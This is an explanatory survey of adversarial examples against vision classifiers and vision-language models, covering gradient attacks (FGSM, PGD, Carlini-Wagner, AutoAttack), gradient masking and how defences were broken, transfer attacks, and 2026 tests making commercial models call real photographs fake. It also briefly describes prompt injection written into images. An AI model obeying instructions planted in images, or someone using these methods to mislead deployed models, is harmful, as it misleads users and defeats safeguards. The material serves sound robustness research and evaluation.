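# Adversarial examples in deep vision systems, and whether they become harder to detect as models grow

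## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has stayed the same. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled correctly. They moved each colour value up or down by roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, using the network itself to compute the direction of each move. A person cannot tell the altered picture from the original. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, reports that the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

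Vision models have grown a great deal since 2014, which raises the questions of whether larger models make fewer of these errors and whether the remaining errors are harder to spot. The answer to the second question depends on who or what is checking, which could be a person looking at the picture, a program that screens incoming images, an engineer testing the model before release, or a user who sees only the model's answer.

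### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer represents a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. A neural network passes those numbers through many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each, and ends with one score per label. It returns the label with the highest score. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, which people quote as the network's "confidence".

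Training sets the weights in those sums using a measure of error called the loss. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The panda photograph had a loss of about 0.55 before the change. Afterwards, the network assigned 99.3% to "gibbon", which left at most 0.7% for "panda", so the loss was at least 4.96.

The gradient of the loss gives, for each adjustable number, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient for the pixel values instead, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Most attacks on networks whose internals the attacker can read build on this idea.

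### The formal definition

Write x for the original image, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. Write δ (delta) for the change, a list with one number for every colour value in the image. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and if y is still the correct label for x + δ. This is, in slightly simpler notation, the definition that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use for their public leaderboard of attack-resistant models. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that boils a whole list of changes down to one number for its size. The ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest size the attacker may use.

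Researchers in this field mostly use two norms to measure the difference between an original image and its altered version. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, regardless of how many others change. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale that range to run from 0 to 1. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attacker can therefore change every value in the image at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128.

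The usual score based on this definition is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Nobody can compute this exactly for a realistic network. As Croce and colleagues note, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Testers instead run attacks and count the images that the model still gets right. The figures they publish are upper bounds, because an attack that nobody ran may still fool the model on some of those images.

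### The datasets, and CLIP

A budget is meaningful only for a particular set of images. Two sets are used often, and CIFAR-10 is the smaller. It contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image consists of 3,072 numbers. Croce and colleagues use an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

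Each of those budgets allows changes that the other forbids. If an attacker moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255, the L2 size of the change is about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. But an attacker can shift a single colour value by 127 steps and stay within the L2 budget, while far exceeding the L-infinity budget. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without both the norm and the budget.

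The full ImageNet collection contained 14,197,122 images when Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues described it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Most robustness papers use the part from the annual challenge, which has 1,000 categories of photographs that were collected from Flickr and search engines and labelled by hand. The usual L-infinity budget on ImageNet is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 figure. A third dataset, MNIST, consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Much of the early work used it, but it is too easy to be much of a test for modern models.

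CLIP is a widely used family of models trained to match images with captions. One encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training moves the two lists closer together when the image and text match. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for each possible label and picks the caption whose list is closest to the image's. The definition above then applies unchanged. CLIP also matters because other models contain its image encoder, including many vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

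### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t in advance and succeeds only if f(x + δ) = t. Targeted attacks are harder because every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker knows the full model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit images and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights. A black-box attacker can also build an adversarial example on a surrogate, a different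 model that is open to inspection, and hope that the example transfers to the target.

Black-box access is closer to what most real attackers have. Researchers still test mostly with white-box attacks because they want to know the worst case. For a defended system, the worst case includes an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with the defence in mind.

A white-box attacker, who has full access to the model, can always ignore that access and attack as a black-box attacker would, so a model should never look safer against the white-box attacker. If it does, the test was probably too weak. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this hardness inversion in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, and found signs of it in a number of papers on defences.

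### The discoveries of 2013

People were fooling other learned classifiers well before they fooled deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004 and calls the common belief that it began in 2014 a misconception. The 2004 work was on spam filters, mostly simple linear ones. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to use gradients to attack a much wider range of models.

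One group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, came from computer security. Their paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013 and went online in 2017, treated a classifier as a function that gives each input a suspicion score. They set a maximum distance from the original input and used gradient descent to search for the lowest score within that distance. In a demonstration on MNIST, they altered an image of a "3" so that a linear classifier labeled it a "7", although the altered image looked only faintly like a 7.

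Their serious target was a filter for malicious PDF files that counted keywords in each file's structure. Removing content tends to break a PDF, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords. Adding five to ten was nearly always enough to get a malicious file past a linear classifier. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker had no access to the filter's internals and instead trained a copy on its outputs for 100 sample files. Neural networks at first seemed harder to evade, because their scores were so flat over large regions that the gradient could not guide the search. Adding a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files allowed it to progress again.

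The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), studied deep vision networks and coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They reversed the setup of Biggio and colleagues by choosing a wrong label and then looking for the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that would produce it while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. For every image and network they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. One figure shows altered versions of different photographs, all of which AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, labels "ostrich". Many of the altered images also misled networks that the group had trained separately, some on entirely different images, so overfitting to one training set could not be the whole explanation.

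Most later work uses the term "adversarial example", which Szegedy and colleagues coined, but the standard test follows Biggio and colleagues. The evaluator first sets a limit on how much the attacker can change the input, and the attacker then does as much damage as possible within that limit.

### Failures that look similar

Random noise also changes every pixel, but it usually has little effect on a network's accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues tested both kinds of change on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, yet accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that some random changes raise a network's scores and others lower them, so their effects cancel on average, whereas an attacker chooses the sign of each change so that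 the effects add up.

Natural corruption, such as fog, blur or a poor camera, is usually visible and involves no attacker. Croce and colleagues keep a separate leaderboard for it, which ranks models by average accuracy over many types and strengths of corruption. Robust accuracy measures performance under the worst change within a budget, so a model with high average accuracy under corruption can still have low robust accuracy.

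Unfamiliar inputs cause errors too. Gilmer and colleagues mention pedestrians wearing shirts printed with road signs. A car that brakes for such a shirt has made a mistake on an image unlike its training data, but nobody altered anything to cause it.

"Fooling images" are more closely related to adversarial examples. They show nothing a person can recognise, yet networks label them with high confidence. The experiments in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) produced them by simulated evolution. Even when three different networks had to agree, after 4,000 generations their average confidence was at least 90% for images in 231 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes a quicker method, which starts from random noise and follows the gradient towards a chosen class. CIFAR-10 models assigned the resulting unrecognisable noise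 to an object class with confidence as high as 99.99%. Fooling images fall outside the definition because none of the available classes is correct, so the attacker has no y to preserve. Usage varies, though, and Gilmer and colleagues count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, which includes fooling images.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or with the model during training, so the damage is done before the model is put to use. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern during training and later adds the same pattern to an image to trigger the error. NIST classifies backdoors as poisoning and adversarial examples as evasion, its term for attacks on a finished model.

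Vision-language models have made possible another related attack, in which someone writes an instruction into a picture, perhaps in small or faint type, hoping that the model will follow it. The model may read the picture perfectly well and still fail, because it treats text from a stranger as a command from its user. NIST puts this kind of attack in a separate class, prompt injection.

### Two hard cases

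The definition has two conditions that usually go together, a small change and an unchanged label. They can come apart in either direction.

A change can fit the budget and still alter the true label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, which is within a budget that papers commonly use when they count altered pixels. The robustness test still treats "3" as the correct label, so it passes a model that wrongly answers "3" and fails one that correctly switches to "5".

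Switching to another simple norm would not remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch, then added random noise of the same L2 size to the original photograph. The noisy picture still shows a goldfinch. Gilmer and colleagues point to the opposite error. Hardly anyone would notice if a whole image shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most images this change is large in every one of these norms. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a distance measure that always agreed with the true labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any image by finding the nearest labelled neighbour.

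So the budget is a stand-in for the condition people care about, which is that the original label still fits the image. It usually does, but not always. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 network at the standard budget of 8/255 and estimated that about 10% of the resulting images no longer fit their labels. Benchmarks count these invalid images as model failures, but they are not adversarial examples.

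A visible sticker on a stop sign turns dark pixels white and white ones dark, which exceeds any L-infinity budget in normal use. But a driver still sees a stop sign, and most people would take the sticker for ordinary vandalism. The correct label is unchanged and someone added the sticker to cause an error, so if the classifier classifies the sign as something else, this is an adversarial example in every respect except the budget. It makes more sense to say that the budget was wrong for this attacker than that the sticker isn't an adversarial example.

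Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the inputs they can use. Some can only make changes that people can't notice, some can make any change that preserves the content, and some can submit anything that looks real to a person. In 2018 they looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need changes too subtle to notice, and found no compelling example. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign, for instance, can knock it over instead. Croce and colleagues partly agree, saying that a robust model must resist small changes but that this alone is not sufficient.

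The limited evidence from real attackers supports Gilmer and colleagues. NIST describes a commercial phishing detector that judged web pages partly by their appearance and passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these cases. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, and none had used gradients.

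## Computing a perturbation when the model is known

To find an adversarial example, a white-box attacker searches the changes within the budget for one that raises the loss enough to change the label. The methods differ mainly in how thoroughly they search. The simplest takes a single step, and for a linear binary classifier no other change within the budget raises the loss more.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

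Suppose a model multiplies each colour value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products. The total, written w·x, is its score. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The attacker wants to raise the score and may change each value by at most ε.

A change δ adds w·δ to the score, which is the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Each product involves only one colour value, so the attacker can choose each change separately. Where the weight is positive, the best move is up by the full ε, and where it is negative, down by the full ε. In short,

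δ = ε · sign(w),

where sign(w) replaces every weight with +1 or −1. Each colour value now adds ε|wᵢ|, so the score rises by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the score shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the attacker instead moves every value just as far but picks each direction by coin toss, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The two changes have the same L-infinity and L2 sizes, but the first moves the score about 55 times as far as the second.

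The gap widens with the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 values. With the same weights and budget, the chosen signs shift the score by about 47 and random signs by about 0.12. (At the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, both figures halve.) The 47 depends on the weights staying at 0.01 as the image grows, and in a real model they may well be smaller, but the ratio between the two shifts is √n, here 388, for any weights of equal size.

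Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on logistic regression, a model that only computes such a weighted sum and converts it into a probability. Their model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they changed every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%.

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any given image the gradient supplies an approximate one. For a small change δ, the loss rises by roughly δ·∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values. The gradient takes the place of the weights, and the same reasoning gives

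x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to make the panda image. It needs one gradient, which takes about as much computation as one training step on one image. On MNIST, again with ε at 0.25, it made a then-popular type of network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

The method's weakness is that it uses the gradient only at the original image. In a deep network, the gradient may change direction before the perturbation reaches its maximum allowed size, so an image that the model still classifies correctly after one step may still be easy to attack.

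### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update rule is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))).

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings the image back inside the budget if the step has taken it out. A run goes as follows:

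1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip each value so that it lies within ε of its original and within the legal range for pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then perhaps begin again from another random point.

If a pixel's original red value is 120, the budget is 8 steps on the 0–255 scale and α is 2, a value that has reached 127 moves to 129 when the gradient points up, and the projection sets it back to 128. At the next step the gradient may well point down, and the value can then decrease again. Under an L2 budget, the attacker follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection scales down the whole change by a single factor.

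PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change, because the loss of a deep network has many local peaks and PGD can stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at widely separated images, in almost perpendicular directions, but with nearly equal losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They also trained networks on images that PGD had altered. This method, called adversarial training, is the main defence discussed in the later sections on robustness and scale.

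The evidence for the conjecture came from ordinary and adversarially trained networks. PGD can fail badly against other defences, and the result can also depend on the step size, the number of steps and details of the code. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes robustness tests as particularly sensitive to such choices.

### The smallest change: the Carlini–Wagner attack

With PGD, the attacker fixes the budget and raises the loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the question of Szegedy and colleagues: how small a change will produce a chosen wrong label t? The L2 version of their attack minimises

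‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

Zᵢ is the network's raw score for label i, before conversion to a probability. The difference inside g is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the target label t. While it is positive, the network returns a label other than t. The constant κ (kappa) sets how far the target's score must lead before g stops falling. If κ is 0, g stops falling once the target's score equals the highest other score, and after that the search can improve only by making the change smaller. If κ is 5, g keeps falling until the target leads by 5, which gives a larger change and a more confident error.

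The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, leaving the image unchanged minimises the objective, and if it is too large, the search moves towards the target label too quickly and changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner try 20 values of c for each image to narrow down the smallest that works. They avoid clipping by writing each colour value as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any v, and searching over v.

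Carlini and Wagner chose g by comparing seven candidates on MNIST. For randomly chosen target labels, the average L2 change was 3.47 with the gap between raw scores and 4.35 with the ordinary training loss. They attribute the difference to the training loss's gradient, which is tiny around the original image and hundreds of thousands of times larger near the adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on.

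The attack targeted defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains one network with all its scores divided by a constant, then trains a second network in the same way to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The defender drops the division when the second network goes into use. Its scores are then very large, so the probability of the top label is almost exactly 1 and the gradient of the ordinary loss is almost zero, but the raw scores still have useful gradients. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on 100% of images, with or without the defence.

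### Four attacks in one: AutoAttack

By 2020 dozens of papers had proposed defences, and most had tested them with PGD at settings they chose themselves. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to replace these tests with one that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks at fixed settings. A model gets credit for an image only if it classifies that image correctly under all four.

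The first attack is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

The second attack uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

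−(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the raw score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The top line is the correct label's lead. Dividing by another gap between scores cancels their scale, so that multiplying every score by 1,000 changes neither the label nor the loss. The ordinary loss lacks this property. On one published CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein found that its gradient was exactly zero for almost every colour value, because the computer had rounded it off. PGD achieved little until they divided the scores by a constant, which changes none of the model's answers. The version inside AutoAttack is targeted and tries the nine most likely wrong labels in turn.

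The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that makes the model predict another class, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes, reads the model's scores and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries per image. It adds the least against most models with usable gradients, but a defence that spoils gradients does not affect it.

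Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. Three CIFAR-10 results illustrate what each part of AutoAttack adds. One is for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and the other two are for defences published in 2020 by Pang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent at a budget of about 8/255.

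| Defence | PGD, ordinary loss | PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four | As published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.40 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.40 |

A tester who ran only the first attack on Pang and colleagues' model would have reported 89% accuracy, when the true figure was zero. On Xiao and colleagues' model, FAB failed on every image, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, the same as without any attack. The attack that doesn't use gradients was more effective on this model than all those that do. The model's accuracy against the combined attacks is lower than against any single one because different attacks succeed on different images.

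AutoAttack is still the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, recommended it only as a minimum test.

### Gradient masking

The last two rows of the table, like defensive distillation, are cases of gradient masking. A defence masks gradients if it makes the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples but doesn't remove the examples themselves. This makes the model's failures harder for a tester to find, but the model is no safer against a determined attacker.

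Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three ways that defences obscure gradients and found a way round each. Some defences insert a step that has no usable derivative, such as a program that cleans up the image before the network reads it. The attacker runs that step as normal when computing the network's output, but computes the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. This approximation is close because a cleaned image closely resembles the original. Other defences transform the image at random, which makes any single gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. A third group passes the image through a long computational loop, in which gradients vanish or explode. The attacker can then rewrite the problem to search directly among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

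Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued for robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of those completely and one partially, within the budgets set in the original papers. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy when tested without added adversarial training. The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

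Those defences are no longer current, but later ones were broken too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them. It includes a later review in which researchers broke all thirteen of the defences they examined, which had been published between 2018 and 2020.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

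- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, the hardness inversion that Gilmer and colleagues describe.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images, although the attacker could replace the picture altogether.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

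It became common to check a new defence against this list and treat a clean result as proof that the defence didn't mask gradients. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences, particularly those that inject random noise into the network, can mask gradients without showing the five signs. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

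Passing AutoAttack doesn't prove that a model is robust either. A newer kind of defence adds dummy classes to the labels a model can return. Standard attacks stop when any incorrect label has the top score, and a dummy class is the easiest such label to reach. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains that this counts as a successful attack even though it doesn't harm the defender, so the test overestimates the model's robustness. The gradients may be good, and the fault is in the attack's objective. Established methods can have problems too. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites work showing that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients at some training settings. It also cites work showing that defences which clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, owed part of their apparent robustness to faulty gradients and to tests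 that ran the random cleaning only once.

### The dispute over the multi-resolution ensemble

Masking is hard to rule out even when researchers are looking for it. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a classifier meant to resist attacks without adversarial training. It makes four versions of each small image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and adds noise and slight random shifts in position, contrast and colour to each. The network takes all four together as one input. The design was inspired by the human eye, which constantly makes small movements and so never works from a single still frame.

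The second part of the design uses the network's inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer and found that an attack on the final answer left most of the earlier answers intact. When they altered an image of a dog so that the network returned "car", the classifiers on the middle layers mostly still returned "dog". They therefore combined the layers' answers with a rule they call CrossMax. For each layer, the rule subtracts the highest score from all of that layer's scores. For each label, it then subtracts the highest score that any layer gave the label from all of the label's scores, and takes the third-highest result as the label's final score. One extreme score from a single layer cannot decide the result, so an attacker has to change several layers' answers at once.

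A combination of three such models had a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under the version of AutoAttack meant for models with random components. The best figures on the leaderboard at the time were about 74% and 43%. Adding some adversarial training raised the new model's scores to about 78% and 51%. Attacks on this model also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, whereas attacks on most networks look like noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that models with this property will generally be robust. They also tested variants of CrossMax and concluded that it was very unlikely to be masking gradients by accident.

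Their own tables listed a worst-case accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-100 but an accuracy of 37% under one of the component attacks, and a worst-case score should not exceed its lowest component. The model's random components may explain this, since an altered image that fools the model on one pass may not fool it on the next.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, then re-examined the defence and concluded that it masks gradients. On 100 test images from each dataset, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. An adaptive attack reduced these figures to about 11% and 14%. The design could hamper an ordinary attack because the noise makes each gradient partly random, and because the layer that supplies the third-highest score changes as the attacker pushes that score up. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had presented the changing layer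 as a strength.

The figures of 11% and 14% come from a corrected version. The first version reported accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced this to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its 8/255 budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four, and by the end it could be as large as 160/255, which anyone would notice. Zhang and Florian Tramèr, the group's senior member, both acknowledged the mistake in December 2024.

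Fort also objected that the group had attacked a demonstration version of the model. When he ran a correctly bounded attack on a stronger version, the preliminary robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was above 20%. This result still doesn't support the original claim. The version that Zhang and colleagues attacked scored 47.9% under AutoAttack, almost exactly the published figure, so it was not a much weaker model. The difference between 14% and a figure above 20% is also small compared with the drop from 48%. The defence seems to provide some real robustness, but most of the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack was due to the attack failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

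Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks shouldn't count. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, a house that the model now labelled "road" and a sea that it labelled "mountain", and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. They mostly agreed with the model. That would make these images invalid, but two images are too few to estimate how often this happens. Even if it happened 10% of the time, as Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for their own, quite different network, the corrected figure for CIFAR-100 could rise from 14% to about 24% at most, half of what the original paper reported.

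## Attacks that carry over to models the attacker cannot inspect

The gradient attacks described so far need the target's weights, which the companies behind the most widely used models keep private. An attacker can instead make the image on a surrogate model and submit it to the target. If the target gets the image wrong too, the attack has transferred. Many of the images Szegedy and colleagues made in 2013 transferred in this way.

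A query attack, such as the Square Attack in AutoAttack, also works without the weights, but it uses the target's answers to adjust the image, often over thousands of attempts. Square Attack needs the model's scores, which many services do not return, but *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists early methods that need only the returned label. One of these, the Boundary Attack, starts from an image that the target already gets wrong and gradually moves it towards the original, keeping only the moves that leave the answer wrong. All these requests take time and may attract attention, whereas a transfer attack can succeed with a single submission.

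An altered image transfers when it fools more than one model. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that works on many different images, whether or not it transfers. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2017) showed that a single faint pattern could make a network misclassify most ordinary photographs. Universal perturbations don't work for every kind of attack, however. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tested attacks on measures of a model's confidence. A universal pattern did no better than random noise of the same size, although changes computed separately for each image did a great deal of damage.

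### Why several surrogates work better than one

An adversarial image made on one surrogate exploits weaknesses specific to that model as well as weaknesses that other models share, and only the shared ones carry over. How much carries over depends on the pair of models. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), which tested models on matching pictures with captions, images made on one CLIP model fooled another CLIP model about 84% of the time but fooled ALBEF, which has a different architecture, only 32% to 50% of the time.

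The usual remedy, introduced in 2016, is to search for one change that works well on average across several surrogates. A change that exploits a quirk of one surrogate out of ten improves the average only a tenth as much as a change that works equally well on all ten. The search therefore tends to find shared weaknesses, which a model outside the set is more likely to have too.

*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an attack gains from using more surrogates, the models the attacker holds. The paper compares surrogates to training examples. An attack has to generalise from them to models the attacker has never seen, so more surrogates should help for the same reason that more data helps. The paper also proves that if the T surrogates were independent random draws from the whole population of classifiers, the attacker's image would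 approach the best possible one at a rate of 1/√T, so four times as many surrogates would halve the remaining distance. Real surrogates are not independent, since most were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and the paper uses the theorem only as motivation.

For the experiment they collected 64 image classifiers of many designs and attacked seven others, using 100 photographs, five target classes and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They varied the number of surrogates from 1 to 64 and found that the success rate followed

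success rate = α · log T + C.

The slope α depends on the target model's architecture, while C also depends on the attack settings and the class the attacker is aiming for. Under this formula, each doubling of T adds the same amount to the success rate. If one surrogate gave 10% and two gave 20%, then four would give 30% and 64 would give 70%. The formula must eventually fail because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. With few surrogates, the results also varied a lot depending on which models were in the set.

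The pattern also depends on the search method. With 30 surrogates, the models' gradients pointed in such different directions that their plain average was close to zero and the search stalled. The straight-line fit appeared only with methods that reduce these differences.

Liu and colleagues then used 12 public CLIP models as surrogates against commercial vision-language models and reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4o. However, this was with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the one in the classifier experiments, and a lenient measure that counts a success whenever the model's description mentions the attacker's chosen object. On that measure, the rates were 99% for cats, 97% for birds, 91% for ships, 89% for deer and 52% for cars. At 8/255, they ranged from 22% to 58%. A stricter measure, which rejects images that look badly corrupted, gave rates above 30% for most classes at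 8/255.

An attack's success depends on its method as well as the number of surrogates. Nie and colleagues attacked six commercial models with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and succeeded 60.0% of the time with one surrogate, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four. An older method succeeded 46.2% of the time with the same three surrogates. The main difference is that the older method compares images using only the last layer of each surrogate, whereas Nie and colleagues use several late layers and add captions of the two images.

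### The May 2026 tests of production models

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Jie Zhang, Pura Peetathawatchai, Florian Tramèr and Avital Shafran used an old method, PGD, to attack six commercial or openly released vision-language models. They ran PGD on a set of public CLIP models, mostly with a perturbation limit of 8/255, changing each picture until the CLIP encoders gave it nearly the same embedding as some other picture or phrase. They then submitted the altered pictures to the six models. They chose a basic attack so that the results would be a lower bound on what a capable attacker could achieve.

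In one test, they altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 landing and the attacks of September 11, to match the phrase "fake news". They asked each model five times whether each picture was authentic. In another test, they altered photographs of ten public figures to match each of the other nine, which gave 90 images. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

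| Model | Calls a real event fake | Names the attacker's chosen person | Fails to name the person shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | declines to name people | declines to name people |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5 | declines to name people | declines to name people |
| Gemini | 100.0 | 22.2 | 84.4 |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5 | 54.4 | 95.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5 | 35.6 | 95.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5 | 48.9 | 87.8 |

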